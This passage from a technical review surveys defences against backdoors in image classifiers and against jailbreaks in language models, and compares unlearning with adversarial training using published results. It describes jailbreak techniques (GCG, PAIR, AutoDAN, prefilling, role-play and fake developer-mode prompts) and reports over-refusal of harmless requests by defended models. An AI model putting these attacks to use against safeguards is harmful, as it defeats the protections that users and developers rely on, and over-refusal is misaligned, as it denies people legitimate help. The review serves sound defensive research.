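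Under the linear assumption, g(x) is fixed, so two models that give the same outputs on the training pictures respond to further training in the same way. In the example with a and b, the purified model relearned faster because its gradient with respect to b was 5 instead of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues' theory excludes such differences, which relearning tests reveal, so it can motivate a defence but can't prove that the backdoor won't return.

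In practice, a defender can only approximate the condition, because the clean model's weights are unknown and, for some attacks, the backdoor and clean tasks are far from orthogonal. In the SIG and Narcissus attacks, for example, all the poisoned pictures really belong to the target class, so the trigger's features become entangled with the class's.

### How BI-BAU approximates the condition

Zhu and colleagues apply the condition to adversarial examples by requiring that the poisoned model assign the altered picture to the target class and that a clean model still classify it correctly. SAU's search doesn't require the clean model to be correct, so it also finds ordinary errors that a clean model might make. BI-BAU is meant to exclude these errors.

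Because no clean model is available, BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) uses the model under repair in its place and improves the estimate as training goes on. For each clean picture, 20 steps of PGD look for a perturbation that does three things:

- It makes the poisoned model misclassify the picture. If the defender knows the target class, the search aims for that class.
- It keeps the output of the model under repair close to the correct answer.
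- It shifts the features that enter the final layer in the direction in which the poisoned model's final-layer weights differ from the current ones. A setting called k determines how far the search also preserves the picture's original features.

BI-BAU starts with two identical models, so the first two aims largely cancel out. The search becomes more informative as the models diverge.

BI-BAU then trains on the clean and altered pictures with cross-entropy on the true class. It adds a penalty for changing weights that matter for clean pictures. A second penalty, 1/(1 + d), shrinks as the model moves away from the poisoned weights. Here d is the squared distance from those weights, with most emphasis on the ones that matter for the altered pictures. Despite its name, BI-BAU is therefore a form of adversarial training by the definitions used here. It has no term that directly lowers the probability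 of the wrong class.

Zhu and colleagues tested which parts of their method matter, using the same four attacks as in their test of plain adversarial training. One group of terms protects clean accuracy, and the other aligns the search and the weight updates with the backdoor.

| Method | ACC | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.12 | 5.32 | 65.67 |
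| With the clean-accuracy terms | 87.08 | 10.15 | 74.62 |
| With the backdoor-alignment terms | 80.82 | 3.00 | 6.82 |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.16 | 1.60 | 5.50 |

The alignment terms account for almost all the difference in relearning. Before retraining, they lower ASR by only about two points, which alone would hardly justify the lost accuracy.

BI-BAU's overall ASR on CIFAR-10 was 12.48% after retraining, close to the 10.04% for exact purification. It did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where average ASR rose from 4.44% to 31.91% and ASR for SIG reached 96.72%. Clean accuracy on that dataset fell from about 48% to 36%. Zhu and colleagues also designed attacks to entangle the trigger with the target class. Against these, BI-BAU kept ASR below 10% after retraining but lost 17.6 points of clean accuracy.

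Another reservation is that Zhu and colleagues varied BI-BAU's settings by attack. They set k to 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and two attacks designed to evade defences. They also changed the learning rate and one of the penalty weights for these harder attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose the settings this way, so the results probably show BI-BAU at its best.

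### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

If poisoning shifts the weights in a particular direction, a defender might estimate that direction and subtract it. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, do this with CLIP, a large OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. Their method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic), fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned model on triggered pictures with the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor. The resulting change in the weights, τ, is an estimate of the backdoor's direction. The defender then subtracts a multiple of it from the poisoned model:

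θ_purified = θ_poisoned − α · τ

The defender uses a small validation set to choose α, the strength of the subtraction. If fine-tuning took a single gradient step, the subtraction would be the same as one step of gradient ascent on the wrong label. With many steps, the methods differ because gradient ascent keeps recomputing its direction as the model deteriorates, whereas TBAR computes the direction while the model still works and then moves a limited distance the opposite way.

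Abdelraheem and colleagues tested TBAR using 2,000 pictures containing a known trigger. Against a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, it reduced ASR from 99.96% to 0.02%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.77% to 85.61%. On ImageNet-1K, ASR fell from 93.56% to 1.96%, and accuracy from 67.23% to 63.85%. They report that the method still removes backdoors and keeps more than 90% of the original clean accuracy when the defender has to reconstruct the trigger.

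They explain the success by "weight disentanglement", meaning that the clean task's shift affects only clean pictures and the backdoor's shift affects only triggered ones. To test this, they compared a model with both shifts to models with one each, and the predictions mostly agreed on the relevant pictures. The test is partly circular, because they defined the clean shift as whatever remained after subtracting enough of the backdoor shift to bring ASR to zero. A more independent result is that a direction estimated from a poisoned ImageNet-1K model also worked on models trained on other datasets with the same trigger. One of these models had a different target class, so the direction seems to include something about the trigger itself.

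TBAR comes closer to meeting Zhu and colleagues' condition than SAU does, since it acts on the weights directly and is meant to reverse the shift that poisoning caused. But τ comes from strengthening an existing backdoor, which may not change the weights in the same way as learning it did. In the model with a and b, the strengthening step would change both weights, because each has a non-zero gradient. With a at 5 and b at 2, a small step raises a by 2 units for every 5 units it adds to b. Subtracting in that proportion brings b to 0 when a has fallen only to 4.2. The trigger would then have no effect on the score, but most of the detector would remain. As with SAU, a low ASR after subtraction therefore doesn't show whether the backdoor has been removed or only suppressed, and a relearning test is needed to find out.

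### Shortcuts that adversarial training creates

Adversarial training can also produce a backdoor-like association in an unpoisoned model. This happens in fast adversarial training, which saves time by finding each perturbation with one gradient step instead of the several that PGD uses. It sometimes ends in "catastrophic overfitting", when the model suddenly becomes very resistant to the one-step attack but loses all resistance to stronger attacks.

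Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the perturbation has become a kind of trigger. The attack computes it from the picture's true label, so it can carry information about that label, and the model learns to read the answer from the perturbation. In a planted backdoor the trigger leads to the attacker's class, whereas here it leads to the correct one. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 16 of 255 levels:

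| Model | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step training, before the collapse | 54.69 | 34.31 | 26.01 |
| One-step training, at the end | 80.80 | 76.62 | 0.00 |
| With a penalty on patterns shared within a class | 73.34 | 44.15 | 33.99 |
| With a penalty on outlying weights | 74.84 | 46.81 | 36.21 |

A developer who tested the final model only with the attack used in training would see 76.62% and think it robust.

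The best evidence for the trigger explanation is that penalising shared patterns prevented the collapse. The penalty discourages perturbations that look alike for all pictures of a class. But in the collapsed models, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, which is surprising if they determine which class the model predicts. Zhao and colleagues reply that the class-specific pattern is only a small part of each perturbation.

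They also found unusually large weights in the collapsed models and suggest that these form the shortcut. Penalising such weights prevented the collapse, but the penalty was less reliable against "unlearnable" pictures, which Zhao and colleagues consider a stronger version of the same phenomenon. A model trained with the penalty reached 86.71% accuracy on clean pictures when perturbations were limited to 4 levels, but only 46.57% when the limit was 8, compared with 86.32% for adversarial training at that higher limit.

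This shortcut probably doesn't explain why backdoors survive the defences described above. SAU uses five search steps and BI-BAU uses twenty, and Zhao and colleagues report that multi-step training tends not to collapse in this way.

Fine-tuning on clean pictures helps here too, but only temporarily. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a collapsed model for one pass over the data. The model regained its resistance to PGD, but they report that the collapse tends to recur. One-step training keeps producing the perturbations that created the shortcut, whereas a purified classifier no longer trains on the pictures that planted its backdoor.

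## Lowering harmful answers and teaching refusals in language models

Jailbreak prompts for the same request can look completely different, but the ones that work tend to produce much the same harmful answer. A defender can therefore train the model either to refuse the request or to be unlikely to produce the harmful answer. Training it to refuse only works if the model recognises the request in whatever form it arrives. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue for targeting the answer because the defender then has to cover only a well-defined set of harmful outputs, and doesn't need to find every input that could produce them.

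The way language models write text also matters here. The model chooses each token based on the prompt and on everything it has written so far, so the log-probability of an answer y to a request x is a sum over the answer's tokens:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

A refusal normally starts with the first few words, so refusal training mostly changes how the model begins. If an attack gets the model past that point and into a harmful answer, the model is in a situation that none of its refusal examples cover. Answer-side training lowers the probability of tokens throughout the harmful answer. Far into the answer, the preceding text is similar whichever prompt came first.

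### Five losses

In the formulas below, x is a harmful request, y_h is a harmful answer to it, and y_s is a refusal. P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under an unchanged copy. The weights α and γ set how much each term counts. K is the cross-entropy on helpful answers to harmless questions, a retain term that keeps the model from refusing everything.

Refusal fine-tuning is ordinary cross-entropy on refusals:

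α · [−log P(y_s | x)] + K

This makes the refusal more probable. The harmful answer doesn't appear in the formula, so its probability falls only as a side effect.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it as a simpler way to fit models to human rankings. For safety training, the refusal is the preferred answer:

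α · [−log σ(β · (s − h))] + K

Here s = log [P(y_s | x) / P₀(y_s | x)], h is the same quantity for y_h, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Both s and h start at zero and measure how much each answer's log-probability has changed. The gradient has a toward term that raises the probability of the refusal and an away term that lowers that of the harmful answer, but the loss depends only on the difference between s and h. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If s falls to −5 and h to −20, the loss drops to 0.20, although the refusal is now about 150 times less probable than it was originally.

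Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, dropped the preferred answer from DPO to get a loss for making models forget training texts. The negative preference optimisation (NPO) loss is, up to a constant factor, −log σ(−β · log r), where r is the unwanted text's current probability divided by its original one. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β / (r^β + 1). This multiplier starts at 1. Once the text is 100 times less probable, it is 0.02 for β = 1 and 0.77 for β = 0.1, so a small β makes NPO behave more like gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, they proved that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

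The unlikelihood loss from the earlier sections also shrinks towards zero as an output becomes less likely, but it would be useless if applied to a whole answer at once. A 300-token answer with a perplexity of 1.84 has a probability of about 10^(−79), so −log(1 − p) is practically zero before training starts. Welleck and colleagues avoided this by penalising tokens one at a time, while NPO compares the answer's probability with its original value.

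Safe Unlearning, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, adds refusals and a retain term to NPO:

α · [−log σ(−β · h)] + γ · [−log P(y_s | x)] + K

The first term of the loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer, the second raises the probability of the refusal, and the third preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. Unlike DPO, this loss rewards the refusal separately, so the model can't fully minimise it just by reducing the harmful answer's probability to zero.

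The other two methods act on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each token. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), where its purpose was to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Let v be the hidden state for a token of harmful text, w the hidden state for a token of harmless text, and v₀ and w₀ the same states in the unchanged model:

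α · ‖v − c · u‖² + ‖w − w₀‖²

The vector u points in a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets its length. RMU therefore pushes the hidden states of all harmful text toward one arbitrary point, while keeping those of harmless text where they were. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes the effect on harmful text as a "collapse".

Circuit breakers, the method of Zou and colleagues, only require that the hidden state for harmful text stop resembling the original one:

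α · max(0, cos(v, v₀)) + ‖w − w₀‖

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It starts at 1 because the two models are identical at first, and the loss stops lowering it once it reaches 0, so any perpendicular direction satisfies the loss. Zou and colleagues also tried a fixed random target like RMU's, but training failed to converge in their setup.

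Neither method has a loss term for refusals. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests from the training texts and kept only the answers, because the requests would have triggered refusals instead of the harmful processing they wanted to disrupt.

### The Safe Unlearning experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, two small chat models with public weights. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and split them at random into 100 for training and 100 for testing. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote a harmful answer. The training data also included 1,000 ordinary dialogues, but no jailbreak prompts.

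The study unlearns harmful answers to plainly worded requests. This is not adversarial unlearning as the term is used here, which means generating adversarial prompts and unlearning the model's responses to them. The study compares unlearning with refusal fine-tuning but not with adversarial training.

They tested each model under six conditions:

- Raw: the request as written.
- Manual: the request inside ten hand-written jailbreak prompts, such as role-plays and fake developer modes.
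- AutoDAN: an automated search that evolves readable jailbreak prompts.
- GCG: a gradient-guided search for a string of tokens that makes the model likely to begin a compliant answer.
- PAIR: a second language model that keeps rewriting the request in response to the target model's replies.
- Prefilling: the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model has to continue from there.

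The table gives the ASR in percent on the 100 unseen requests, and the perplexity of harmful answers to those requests. DPO appears twice, once with a large β and once with a small one.

| Model and method | Raw | Manual | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no defence | 67 | 74.2 | 94 | 87 | 73 | 92 | 1.84 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 34 | 27.3 | 77 | 84 | 65 | 85 | 1.96 |
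| DPO, large β | 0 | 7.7 | 19 | 28 | 41 | 0 | 39.9 |
| DPO, small β | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 16,700,000 |
| RMU | 2 | 14.6 | 18 | 23 | 52 | 3 | 4,580 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 7.4 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 21,500 |
| Safe Unlearning | 1 | 1.7 | 4 | 5 | 26 | 0 | 763,000 |
| Llama, no defence | 25 | 67.8 | 91 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 1.71 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 17 | 54.3 | 78 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 1.74 |
| DPO, large β | 0 | 24.1 | 42 | 34 | 48 | 12 | 2.20 |
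| DPO, small β | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 855,000 |
| RMU | 0 | 0.5 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 33,700 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 3.9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1,760,000 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 589,000 |

Under the GCG attack, Mistral gave harmful answers to 87% of the unseen requests with no defence, 84% after refusal fine-tuning and 5% after Safe Unlearning. With 100 requests, chance could easily explain the three-point difference between no defence and fine-tuning, but not the 79-point difference between fine-tuning and Safe Unlearning.

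The undefended models are probably a little more vulnerable than the released versions. To keep the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on the same ordinary dialogues as the defended models, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A classifier with a reported accuracy of about 94.5% judged the answers, so differences of a few points near zero don't mean much.

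Refusal fine-tuning halved Mistral's compliance with raw requests and cut its compliance with manual jailbreaks from 74.2% to 27.3%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. It had almost no effect on GCG and prefilling, which both aim to get the model past the opening of its answer.

The results on the training requests help to explain the failure. The table averages the six conditions:

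| Method | Mistral, training requests | Mistral, unseen | Llama, training requests | Llama, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.7 | 81.2 | 63.9 | 70.6 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 59.0 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| Safe Unlearning | 3.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Refusal fine-tuning did about as badly on requests used in training as on new ones, so unfamiliar topics explain little of its failure. A Llama model trained to refuse a particular request still complied most of the time when an attack changed the request's wording or the start of the answer.

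The pattern held on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GCG attacks succeeded 62% to 64% of the time after refusal fine-tuning and 1% to 5% of the time after Safe Unlearning. The GPTFuzzer and DRA attacks gave similar results, though DRA still succeeded against the Mistral model 14% of the time. *SafeLLM* (2025) used Safe Unlearning as a baseline on older models and found lower attack success rates for its own unlearning method for every combination of model and attack.

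### How improbable the answers become

A perplexity of 1.84 means that the undefended Mistral gives the tokens of a harmful answer a typical probability of 0.54. Refusal fine-tuning lowers this only to 0.51, while Safe Unlearning lowers it to about one in a million. A model fine-tuned on refusals is therefore still almost as likely as before to produce each next token of a harmful answer, once something makes it start one.

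DPO can act as either preference training or unlearning, depending on β. Its gradient on the two answers is proportional to σ(−β(s − h)), which starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 when β(s − h) reaches 3. With β = 1, this happens once training has raised the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer by a factor of 20. With β = 0.1, the factor is 10^13, so training continues much longer. These β values are illustrative, since Zhang and colleagues don't report theirs. On Llama, with the same loss and data, their large β gave a perplexity of 2.20 and a GCG success rate of 34%, while their small β gave 855,000 and 2%. They count DPO as an unlearning method only when β is small, so preference training and unlearning differ in degree.

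They conclude that a defence needs to unlearn harmful answers "sufficiently". The broad pattern supports this, but higher perplexity doesn't reliably mean a stronger defence. Safe Unlearning gave Mistral 35 times the perplexity that circuit breakers did, yet PAIR attacks succeeded more often against Safe Unlearning. DPO with a large β barely raised Llama's perplexity but cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 87% to 12%.

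Part of the reason is that perplexity averages over tokens. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of one word in the stock opening of an unseen harmful answer fell from 0.230 to less than 2 in 100 billion. In a 300-token answer, a fall that large in a single token's probability would raise the perplexity by only about 8%. A model that almost never starts the answer may therefore show only a small rise in perplexity. A perplexity of several hundred thousand requires very low probabilities across much of the text, which fits the near-zero success of prefilling against Safe Unlearning.

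Zhang and colleagues used the same uncensored model to write the harmful answers for training and for the perplexity test, so some of the increase in perplexity on unseen requests could come from unlearning that model's style. The attack success rates don't have this problem, because they are based on the defended model's own answers. It is also unclear whether high perplexity means that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

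### Over-refusal, nonsense and harmless knowledge

XSTest is a set of harmless questions worded so that they sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues used 250 of them to measure over-refusal, and MT-Bench, a test scored out of ten, to measure general conversational ability:

| Method | Over-refusal, Mistral (%) | Over-refusal, Llama (%) | MT-Bench, Mistral | MT-Bench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.53 | 6.74 |
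| Refusal fine-tuning | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.53 | 6.76 |
| DPO, large β | 17.6 | 8.8 | 5.64 | 6.90 |
| DPO, small β | 24.4 | 35.6 | 5.74 | 6.95 |
| RMU | 2.0 | 11.6 | 6.16 | 6.63 |
| Circuit breakers | 10.0 | 5.2 | 6.18 | 6.79 |
| Safe Unlearning | 7.2 | 29.6 | 5.55 | 6.78 |

Llama with Safe Unlearning refused 74 of the 250 harmless questions, compared with 11 after refusal fine-tuning. That is a serious drawback for a public chatbot, and the MT-Bench score doesn't reflect it. Answer-side training doesn't always cause this many refusals, since circuit breakers defended Llama about equally well and refused only 13. DPO and Safe Unlearning both combine an away term with a refusal term, but that combination probably doesn't explain the problem by itself, because on Mistral, Safe Unlearning refused fewer harmless questions than circuit breakers did.

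Adding harmless questions that resemble harmful ones to the retain set reduces over-refusal. Zou and colleagues included XSTest, a test for over-refusal, in theirs, so they had to measure over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from real users instead. Their method, circuit breakers, raised the refusal rate on these requests from 2.0% to 3.4% for a Mistral model and from 2.2% to 6.2% for a Llama model.

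Safe Unlearning needs its extra terms. Without the retain term, Llama's MT-Bench score dropped from 6.78 to 3.23, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only about a point. Without the refusal term, both models answered harmful requests with meaningless repeated text.

Circuit breakers often produce nonsense too, which the classifier counts as safe. Purified image classifiers similarly moved triggered pictures to other wrong classes. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) offers an explanation for RMU's gibberish. If every token of a harmful text has roughly the same hidden state, the next token hardly depends on the previous ones, so the model's scores for possible next tokens become close to random and it writes gibberish with low confidence. Gibberish is as useless as a refusal to someone attempting misuse,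 but a user whose harmless question sets off the same mechanism gets no explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether unlearning had removed harmless knowledge closely related to the harmful knowledge. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions to test this, such as how cash machines work or what a VPN can legally be used for. After Safe Unlearning, Llama still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%.

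This fits with Llama's 29.6% over-refusal if the wording explains the difference. The 100 questions sound harmless and the XSTest ones don't, so the model may keep the information but refuse when a question sounds suspicious. The 100 questions are also a fairly mild test, since they are general and their topics are some distance from the harmful answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* found more damage with RMU on a stricter test. The model kept its general biology and computer science knowledge, but its accuracy on introductory virology and computer security also fell.

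### Why unseen requests are affected

Training Mistral and Llama to make 100 harmful answers less likely also made them resist 100 requests they had never seen. Zhang and colleagues call this a "ripple effect" and explain it by the way models represent harmful text. They plotted the original Llama model's last-layer hidden states in two dimensions. Raw harmful questions formed one cluster, but the same questions inside jailbreak prompts formed other clusters. Harmful answers clustered together, apart from harmless ones. On this account, learning to refuse the raw questions doesn't carry over to the jailbreak prompts, whereas making some harmful answers less likely also makes others in their cluster less likely.

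The argument relies on two kinds of similarity between answers. Different jailbreaks of the same request produce nearly the same answer, which is enough to explain the results on the training requests. The results on unseen requests can be explained this way only if answers to different requests are also related. Zhang and colleagues found that such answers often share stock openings and practical steps, such as using false identity papers. The model seems to unlearn the openings only in harmful contexts, since the probability of "Here" at the start of an answer about Japanese business etiquette hardly changed, from 0.934 to 0.928.

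A plot of clusters can't show that the clustering causes the effect. The harmful and harmless answers also respond to different questions, so they differ in subject as well as in harmfulness. A better test would train on some kinds of harm and measure the effect on others that vary in how similar they are to the first. Zhang and colleagues instead split a single benchmark at random, so most unseen requests probably resembled some in the training set, although their paper's title suggests a transfer from theft to bomb-making.

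Zou and colleagues ran such a test on circuit breakers. They divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each and attacked every model with requests from all six. Each model resisted attacks in its own category. Its resistance in other categories depended largely on how close they were to its training data, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities transferred better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. This supports the explanation by similarity, but it also means that defenders can't count on the ripple effect to turn a few examples of one harm into protection against a very different one.

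### Harms without a fixed answer

PAIR was the most successful attack on Safe Unlearning, with success rates of 26% for Mistral and 15% for Llama. It was also the most successful against circuit breakers and DPO with a small β. Zhang and colleagues found that many failures involved open-ended requests, such as a persuasive article that plays down a historical atrocity. Unlike bomb-making instructions, which share most of their content, such articles can use entirely different arguments, so unlearning has no fixed answer to make improbable.

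That can't be the full explanation, because GCG and PAIR attacked the same 100 requests, yet GCG succeeded on only 5 against Mistral. The open-ended requests must become harder to defend against when PAIR rewrites them. Perhaps PAIR's rewording leads the model to a milder or fictional version of the answer, further from the texts it has unlearned, whereas GCG optimises for the standard compliant opening, which training has made extremely improbable. Comparing the perplexity of the answers each attack obtains could test this.

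To look for other weak points, Zhang and colleagues attacked the Llama model using GCG and 240 requests from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark with 16 risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies. Two more types of failure stood out. In the first, the harm is implicit, as when a user asks the model to sort people's profiles by nationality and the result is discriminatory. In the second, the harm depends on context or on the developer's policy. For example, instructions for building a chemical sprayer might help a farmer or an attacker.

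For these requests, the harmful answer may be word for word the same as a harmless one. Making it improbable for every prompt would also deny it to the farmer, so the model has to use the prompt to tell the two situations apart. Answer-side training is best suited to content that the model should not produce for anyone, and Zou and colleagues limit their claims to such content.

### A comparison with an adversarially trained model

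Zou and colleagues included R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG. The table compares R2D2 with circuit breakers applied to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. The average covers ten conditions, including the four attacks shown, and all figures except the MT-Bench scores are percentages.

| Measure | Original model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| ASR, PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
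| ASR, prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| ASR, AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| ASR, average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack used in its training, and much worse against PAIR and prefilling, as we would expect from the distinction between prompts and answers. But R2D2 and the Mistral model differed in more than their defences. R2D2 had a different training history, without the later stages that chat models usually go through, which could explain some of its lower MT-Bench score and perhaps some of its vulnerability. The comparison is also weak evidence about adversarial training in general, because R2D2 was trained against only one type of attack.

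## Adversarial training that also lowers the harmful answer

R2D2 trains on generated jailbreaks, and its loss also lowers the probability of the harmful answer. It does both adversarial training and unlearning, so comparing it with circuit breakers doesn't show how adversarial training alone differs from unlearning.

A defender makes two separate choices. One is whether to train on a harmful request as written or on an adversarially altered version of it. The other is whether the loss raises the probability of a refusal (a toward term), lowers that of the harmful answer (an away term), or does both. This grid places the methods from the previous section beside the ones described below:

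| Loss | Plain harmful request | Adversarially altered request |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the refusal | Refusal fine-tuning | RSFT, target-free latent training, JPU |
| Lowers the harmful answer | NPO, RMU, circuit breakers | Unlikelihood loss with latent attacks |
| Does both | DPO, Safe Unlearning | R2D2, CAT, CAPO, latent adversarial training |

By the definitions used here, the top right cell is adversarial training and the one below it is adversarial unlearning.

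### R2D2

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence) along with their benchmark. It generates jailbreaks with GCG, which needs about 20 minutes to produce one prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters. That is too slow to repeat for every batch, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and goes on improving them as the model changes. Each training step works like this:

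1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, to make the current model more likely to begin a compliant answer with a chosen target string.
3. Compute the loss on these prompts and on ordinary conversations, then update the weights.

Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. For an attack prompt x′, the loss is:

−log P(refusal | x′) − log(1 − P(target | x′)) + K

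K is again the cross-entropy on helpful answers. The middle term is the unlikelihood loss, applied to a whole string. For a long harmful answer to a plain request, this loss would start at practically zero, but here GCG has searched for a prompt that makes the target probable. The loss shrinks as the target becomes less probable, so it acts mainly on attacks that still succeed.

However, it covers only the opening of the answer, which may be why nearly half of the prefilling attacks in Zou and colleagues' tests still succeeded against R2D2.

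Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for 500 steps and measured a GCG success rate of 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. They found a smaller improvement against attacks that differ from GCG, such as PAIR, and suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

R2D2 also refuses many harmless requests. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, wrote 40 harmless requests as commands, in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones in HarmBench. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered a polite version of the same request. It seems to have learned, in part, to refuse a style of sentence. Common tests of knowledge miss this because researchers usually run them without the chat formatting that triggers the refusals.

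### Attacks on embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. CAT, a method from Xhonneux and colleagues, adds a small perturbation to the embedding of each token in the prompt, and the result doesn't have to match any real token. This lets CAT use the same tools as attacks on images, including a size limit ε and a gradient search of ten steps. One adversarial example takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2.

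The search looks for the perturbation δ that makes a chosen harmful answer most probable. The model then trains on the perturbed prompt with this loss:

0.5 · [−log P(refusal | x + δ)] + 0.5 · log P(harmful answer | x + δ) + K

The away term here is gradient ascent, which has no lower bound. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off, usually at −5, below which the term's gradient shrinks to a thousandth. Their printed formula has the inequality reversed, which would almost switch the term off at the start, so it is presumably a misprint. If the loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, −5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 148. By comparison, Safe Unlearning, which trains on plain requests, pushed the perplexity of harmful answers to several hundred thousand.

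They also tried R2D2's away term, −log(1 − p), and couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful. Since R2D2 and latent adversarial training both succeed with that term, the failure may depend on the rest of their setup.

A second method, CAPO, uses the same attacks with a relative of the DPO loss:

(s − h − 1/(2β))²

Here s and h are defined as in DPO, except that the attack is applied only to the trained model, not to the unchanged copy. With β = 0.25, the loss is zero when s exceeds h by exactly 2. A larger gap raises the loss, so CAPO needs neither a cut-off nor a separate term for ordinary conversations.

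The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on 40 harmful requests and the percentage of the 40 harmless commands that each model answered. Each request or command accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 100 |
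| Phi-3-mini | None | 25.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 | 65 |
| | CAPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65.0 | 90.0 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 100 |

Training against perturbed embeddings clearly helps against attacks made of real text, though CAT did little to stop PAIR on Phi-3-mini and Mistral. After CAT, Phi-3-mini also began to refuse about a third of the harmless commands, so R2D2 isn't the only method that causes over-refusal.

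To test whether the attacks matter, Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAPO's loss on requests without attacks. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request in each case. NPO without attacks did no better.

This is hard to reconcile with the Safe Unlearning experiment, in which a loss built on NPO stopped most GCG attacks without training on any. One possible reason is that CAPO stops early, since its loss targets a gap of only 2 between s and h. In the Safe Unlearning experiment, DPO with a large β also stopped early and gave weaker protection. The text to be unlearned may matter too. Safe Unlearning used full harmful answers, while Xhonneux and colleagues used a HarmBench training set built for GCG, whose targets are usually just the openings of answers.

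### Attacks on hidden states

Latent adversarial training applies the attack further into the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the hidden states of the prompt's tokens at four layers, limiting the size of the perturbation at each layer. They expected this to work better than changing the input because hidden states represent more abstract features, closer to a request's meaning than to its wording.

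The attacker and the defender use mirror-image losses. With the perturbation δ in place, they are:

- Attack: −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))
- Defence: −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer))

The defender also trains on harmless prompts without perturbations. For Llama 3, this part of the loss penalises any change from the original model's predictions.

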